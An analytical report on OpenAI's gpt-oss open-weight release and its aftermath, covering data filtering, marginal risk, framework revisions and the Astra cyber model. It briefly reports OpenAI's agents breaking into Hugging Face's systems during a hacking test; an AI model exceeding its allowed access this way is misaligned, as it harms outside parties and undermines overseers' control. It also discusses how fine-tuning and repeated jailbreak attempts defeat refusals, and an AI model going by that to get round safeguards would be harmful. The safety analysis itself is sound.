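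The protection also withstood more fine-tuning than most defences do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing this filtering takes up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Casper and colleagues found that defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps when other researchers attack them. At 100,000 tokens per book, 305 million tokens is about 3,000 books, and collecting that much specialist text would take some effort. But once an attacker has the text, the training might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

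How well data filtering withstands fine-tuning depends heavily on the type of filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore medical knowledge after filtering and after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical tokens took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning, while removing whole documents took only 1.5 times as much. The advantage of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, but gpt-oss-120b is about 65 times larger than the biggest model for which they give these figures.

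Filtering has other limits. The study of protein models, which work with the building blocks of proteins instead of words, found that fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A model with a browser can search for such material itself.

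Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but is sensitive to how developers do it, and they cite gpt-oss as a failure. The cause is hard to identify because developers rarely disclose how much they filtered. Wallace and colleagues found that halving the biology data made disappointingly little difference, but they saw a possible benefit, since an attacker might gain just as little by putting the data back.

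### How small steps add up

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk when judging gpt-oss than it had for earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues explained that a developer can do little about an open model after publishing it. The main choice is whether to release it, so it makes sense to ask how much risk the release would add.

The difficulty is that the answer depends on what others have already released. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50% on some test, and the best open model scores 30%. The test is imprecise, so developers treat any gain of less than five points as no real advance. Five of them then publish models in turn:

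| Model | Score | Gain over the best existing open model | Gain over the original 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 38% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 42% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 46% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 50% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every developer can truthfully report that its model made no real advance, yet the fifth model is dangerous. Each release raises the baseline, which makes the next release easier to justify. If every developer had compared its model with the original 30% baseline, the second model would already have failed the test.

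The baseline moved in this way while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released, which made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. Now gpt-oss is part of the baseline too, so the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss on troubleshooting, where gpt-oss did better than any earlier open model.

One company withholding its model would not necessarily have helped. If the third developer in the example had done so, the fourth developer's model would have been eight points ahead of the best open model and would have failed the test, but only if the developer had applied it. Most developers of open models report nothing like OpenAI's study. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that its competitors would keep releasing open models whatever it did.

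An absolute limit can in principle prevent a series of small steps from adding up to a dangerous model, because it stops any model that crosses it, however small the last step was. OpenAI's High level in biology works this way, since competitors cannot shift its 2021 baseline. The limit is therefore the more important safeguard in the long run, but OpenAI keeps its exact level mostly private.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) proposes matching the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed ones. Models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation. OpenAI tested gpt-oss much more heavily than this would seem to require, since the closed model o3 was already better. But the best closed models keep improving, and a future open model could be well behind them and still be dangerous. The proposal acknowledges that a comparison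 made at release cannot determine how much harm may follow.

### The April 2025 changes to the framework

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, 15 days after Altman promised an open-weight model. The timing does not show that OpenAI changed the rules to allow the release of gpt-oss. The revision probably made no difference to the outcome in biology and hacking, because the old version also allowed OpenAI to release models below the high level.

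One part of the revision was stricter on open models than its critics suggested. Goldman and Kahn report that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The new text does relax the rules for models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has already rated below High. But it also lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test such a model.

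Removing persuasion from the list of tracked risks affected gpt-oss more. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigate people who misused them. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is vaguer than a weapons attack and hard to test before release.

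That defence is fairly good for ChatGPT, whose users OpenAI can watch and ban, but it does not work for a model that people run on their own computers. In the model card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b gave acceptable responses to more than 99% of jailbreak attempts involving abuse, disinformation or hate, but fine-tuning can remove that behaviour. The model card also has no test of how persuasive the model's writing is, although OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, a far weaker writer, partly for fear of propaganda.

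The revision also introduced a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says "we may adjust our requirements" in that case. OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk by doing so, and must remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause narrower than Goldman and Kahn's reading, which was that OpenAI might release even a model with critical risk if a competitor had released a similar one.

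Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI wrote the last condition to avoid such a race. Read strictly, it would stop OpenAI from publishing the weights of a High model because a competitor had done so, since OpenAI could hardly claim to be more protective when users can remove its safeguards too. The condition about overall risk is weaker because it compares OpenAI's model with a world that already contains the competitor's, so successive releases could each add little risk while the total grows.

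OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it says too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework again. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure combines several companies. It is also inexact, because an AI system did most of the initial coding and Zhu checked only part of it by hand.

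Zhu also found that companies often failed to mention changes in their own summaries, especially when a change weakened a commitment. OpenAI did announce both the clause about competitors and the removal of persuasion, so critics could respond within a day. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, but not to list each change.

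## Has OpenAI stayed open since gpt-oss?

Since releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI has published weights only for specialised models. By early November 2026, it had released no general-purpose successor. In that time, Chinese developers published much stronger open models, and Meta returned to open weights.

### Small models for narrow jobs

| Release | Parameters | What it does |
|---|---|---|
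| gpt-oss-safeguard, October 2025 | The same two sizes as gpt-oss | Sorts messages according to a written policy |
| circuit-sparsity, by April 2026 | 0.4 billion | Helps researchers study a model's inner workings |
| Privacy Filter, April 2026 | 1.5 billion | Masks personal details in text |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the first of these, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to judge text. Most moderation software learns a fixed rule from labelled examples, so a website that changes its rule has to retrain the software. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the website supplies a policy written in ordinary language along with each message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. A cooking forum that decided to ban diet advice, for example, would only have to edit its written policy.

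This release added almost no risk, because anyone could already download gpt-oss and fine-tune it. It may have reduced the risk slightly, since companies that run open models on their own machines can now add a free filter, although someone who wants a model for fraud will leave it out.

Privacy Filter followed on 22 April 2026, according to devtake's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a 1.5B PII redactor*. It finds names, addresses, passwords and other personal details, and a hospital could use it to mask them in records before the records leave its own computers. OpenAI started from a text-generating model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels each token. On a standard test, the model found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. It has as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld for nine months, but the 2019 fears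 about generated text do not apply because it cannot generate text.

These models have a small audience compared with gpt-oss. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page showed about 11.7 million monthly downloads of the two gpt-oss models, about 93,000 of the two safeguard models, and 712 of circuit-sparsity. Automated systems account for many downloads, so the figures do not show how many people use the models.

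### No general successor

None of the nine entries in OpenAI's list of releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026 is an open-weight model. They include GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, gave a timeline of the most important open-weight models in a Harvard lecture on 22 October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The only OpenAI model in the timeline is gpt-oss. All four entries for 2026 are Chinese: three versions of Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

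Some developers would like OpenAI to release more open models. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum, one user proposed in detail a 48-billion-parameter model that would learn from GPT-5.5's answers and support 96 languages, 32 of them programming languages. One user's proposal is weak evidence of demand and no evidence of OpenAI's plans.

OpenAI was still using gpt-oss in August 2026, when it published test results for Jalapeño, a chip it designed to run AI models. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* includes measurements made with gpt-oss-120b. A public model is convenient for such tests because rival chipmakers can run it on their own chips. When the results came out, the model was a year old and newer competing models were available.

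### How far open models trail

By September 2026, the best open models were a few months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) collects several measurements. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much to use. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at about four months.

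Mozilla also estimated the lag from METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag translates into a ratio:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model succeeds on 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model does so on tasks of about seven hours. The length of task that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but closed developers tend to restore their lead with each new release. Mozilla took its figures from the index two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate closed models' lead at the end of that week.

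The gap also depends on the type of work. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On professional tasks such as reports and analyses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

In August 2025, OpenAI could offer the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss as an alternative to the best Chinese models. The gpt-oss models have since fallen far behind, and by August 2026 a business choosing an open model by quality alone would probably have picked K3.

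Many developers were already making that choice. OpenRouter passes programmers' requests on to many different models, and in August 2026 eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights, seven of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models easily, so they are not typical of the whole market. Many large companies deal directly with OpenAI or its competitors.

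### The July letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking Washington not to crack down on open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three sell the leading closed models and would gain most from a crackdown.

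The signatories had interests too. Huang argued that open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). But free models also leave users with more money to spend on the chips that run them, which Nvidia sells. Lambert lists this among the reasons companies support open models, because a business benefits when the products people use alongside its own become cheap. OpenAI, by contrast, mainly sells access to models, so a good free model competes with its products.

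This makes the commercial explanation for OpenAI's absence plausible, but a missing signature is weak evidence. OpenAI may have objected to the wording or wanted to avoid committing itself. Google did not sign either, although it publishes the weights of its Gemma models and recently moved them to the permissive Apache licence. Declining to sign therefore does not show that a company opposes open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused to endorse open-weight models, but did not report the same of OpenAI.

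Still, OpenAI had written in favour of open weights to NTIA in 2024 and to the White House in 2025. In July 2026, companies including Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, signed a request that the government not restrict such models. OpenAI's signature would have strengthened that request considerably.

The feared crackdown did not come. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla had signed the letter, so he was partly reporting his own side's success. The government was also reluctant to regulate AI more broadly. At the end of September, a White House meeting with technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, produced only a voluntary agreement. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) described it as asking the companies to police themselves.

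### Meta's return to open weights

Besides signing a letter, Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August under a permissive licence. The small model runs on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay the same day warning against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. He also defended distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from doing this to American models.

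The essay presents openness as a principle, but Meta had also fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company that is behind loses fewer sales by giving a model away. Meta also kept some control over its stronger models. Lambert notes that a company selling access to Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million, and that users must display the words "Built with Muse". OpenAI had released gpt-oss a year earlier with no such conditions.

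In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, Altman, like Zuckerberg, worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI, and said that people should "deeply control the future". Yet OpenAI's best models remained closed. Altman seems to think that people have enough control if they can use a powerful model, even when a company keeps the weights private. OpenAI's actions that summer fit this view. Five days after the open letter, it offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. This access is valuable to a chemist with a hard problem, but much less useful to someone who studies the models themselves and needs the weights.

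### Why Astra's weights stay private

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A month earlier, it had said only that it could not rule this out. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when told only the goal.

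OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

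OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported they would be. The company relies on several layers of protection:

- The model refuses harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
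- Separate programs look for signs of misuse and of unauthorised actions by the model itself, and can stop a task.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter limits.

If Astra's weights were public, only the first layer would remain, and users could train it away. Even if they didn't, a refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of at least one success. OpenAI can tolerate that weakness in a model on its own servers because the other layers may catch the attacker. The standard it applied to gpt-oss, which had to stay below the lower High level, rules out publishing Astra's weights.

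OpenAI also delayed some of its work because of safety findings. It paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, and it held back larger training runs for longer. In October Altman discussed a pause in the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the results of internal alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions. These delays are evidence that OpenAI's tests can constrain its closed models, but they don't show what it would do with an open one.

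### Altman on licensing older models

In a Politico interview published on 4 October, Altman favoured a "lighter-touch" approach to regulation and said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control over AI. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation of the interview, he supported tests and restrictions for the most advanced models but opposed licences for those one or two generations behind, even if some harm resulted.

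Altman was talking about models in general, but his position would particularly help open-weight developers because their models usually trail the frontier. It also fits his May 2023 proposal to Congress to license the most powerful systems. Altman presented this position as a major difference from Anthropic, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would cover only frontier models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. The two companies may be closer on this point than he suggested.

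The proposal depends heavily on what counts as a generation. Thirteen months passed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.1 Sol came out less than four weeks after Astra. If a generation lasts a year, an open model that is four months behind is still at the frontier and would need a licence. If every numbered update counts, the same model might be two generations behind and exempt.

Altman's two principles could also conflict. If open models are about four months behind in hacking as well as in general ability, one of them could match Astra in early 2027. The lag might be longer, because developers of open models may not train for hacking as heavily. But at some point an open model will probably reach the level that OpenAI called Critical in September 2026, and by then it may be a generation behind the newest closed models. In that case, Altman's principle about older models would exempt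 it from licensing, but his principle about catastrophe might forbid the model.

Altman could answer that a dangerous ability becomes less dangerous with time. He spoke of bad things happening "as society figures out the resilience". If defenders can use Astra for a year before attackers get an equivalent model, they can find and repair many of the flaws attackers would use it to exploit. Computer security already relies on delaying release while flaws are fixed, and this approach suits hacking much better than it suited GPT-2. It helps less with biology because human bodies can't be patched like software, although governments can use the time to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

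### What each explanation predicts

The three main explanations of the gpt-oss release lead to different expectations about what OpenAI would do next.

| If OpenAI released gpt-oss because... | It should then have... | What it did by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| tests showed that the risk was low | published other models that passed such tests, and withheld those that failed | Withheld Astra; published only specialised models |
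| rivals' open models threatened its position | answered the stronger ones that followed | Published no general model after gpt-oss |
| it wanted to make a single concession | stopped, or published only models that cost it little | Published only models that cost it little |

OpenAI's decision to keep Astra closed does not help to choose between these explanations. The company has not published the weights of its best language model since GPT-2, and a company worried only about revenue would have kept Astra closed too. A more useful case is a model somewhat better than gpt-oss but well short of Astra.

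Whether a risk-based rule would allow such a model depends on whether the rule measures marginal or absolute risk. The marginal risk would be lower than in 2025 because attackers can already download Kimi K3, so OpenAI could publish something as good as o3 and add very little danger. OpenAI's limit on absolute risk is stricter. The biology version of gpt-oss came close to o3 on several tests, and OpenAI thought even then that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology. A clearly better successor might cross that threshold after malicious fine-tuning, which would be a good reason to withhold it. But without a published study like the one from 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI held a model back for safety or never tried to build one.

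The record fits the rivalry explanation poorly, at least in its simplest form. Altman said in 2025 that the prospect of a world built on Chinese open models had "loomed large" in the decision to release gpt-oss. That prospect became more likely in 2026, yet OpenAI did not respond with another general open-weight model. Suppose someone initially thought the release was equally likely to be a response to rivalry or a single concession, and gave a successor within fifteen months a 70% chance under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second. After fifteen months without a successor, they should think there is a 75% chance that the release was a single concession. This result is sensitive to those guesses, and OpenAI could still publish a successor.

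Rivalry may also have discouraged OpenAI from releasing another open model. In the October interview, Altman described OpenAI as under pressure from open-source models, cheap substitutes and distillation. A strong open model would add to all three pressures, since competitors could build on it, sell access to it and train their own models on its answers, and OpenAI could not limit them. OpenAI had a reason in 2025 to show that it could make a good open model, but after that, another one might have lost it more in sales than it gained in goodwill. Meta's return also gave American businesses another domestic supplier, which weakened the patriotic case for a second gpt-oss.

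Brockman gave a simpler explanation at the launch in August 2025, calling open models "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025). The later releases closely match that description. A website that filters messages with gpt-oss-safeguard can still pay for GPT-6, and a hospital that removes patients' names with Privacy Filter may feel safer sending the remaining text to OpenAI's API. A general open model as good as K3 would be harder to call complementary, because many customers could use it instead of OpenAI's paid models.
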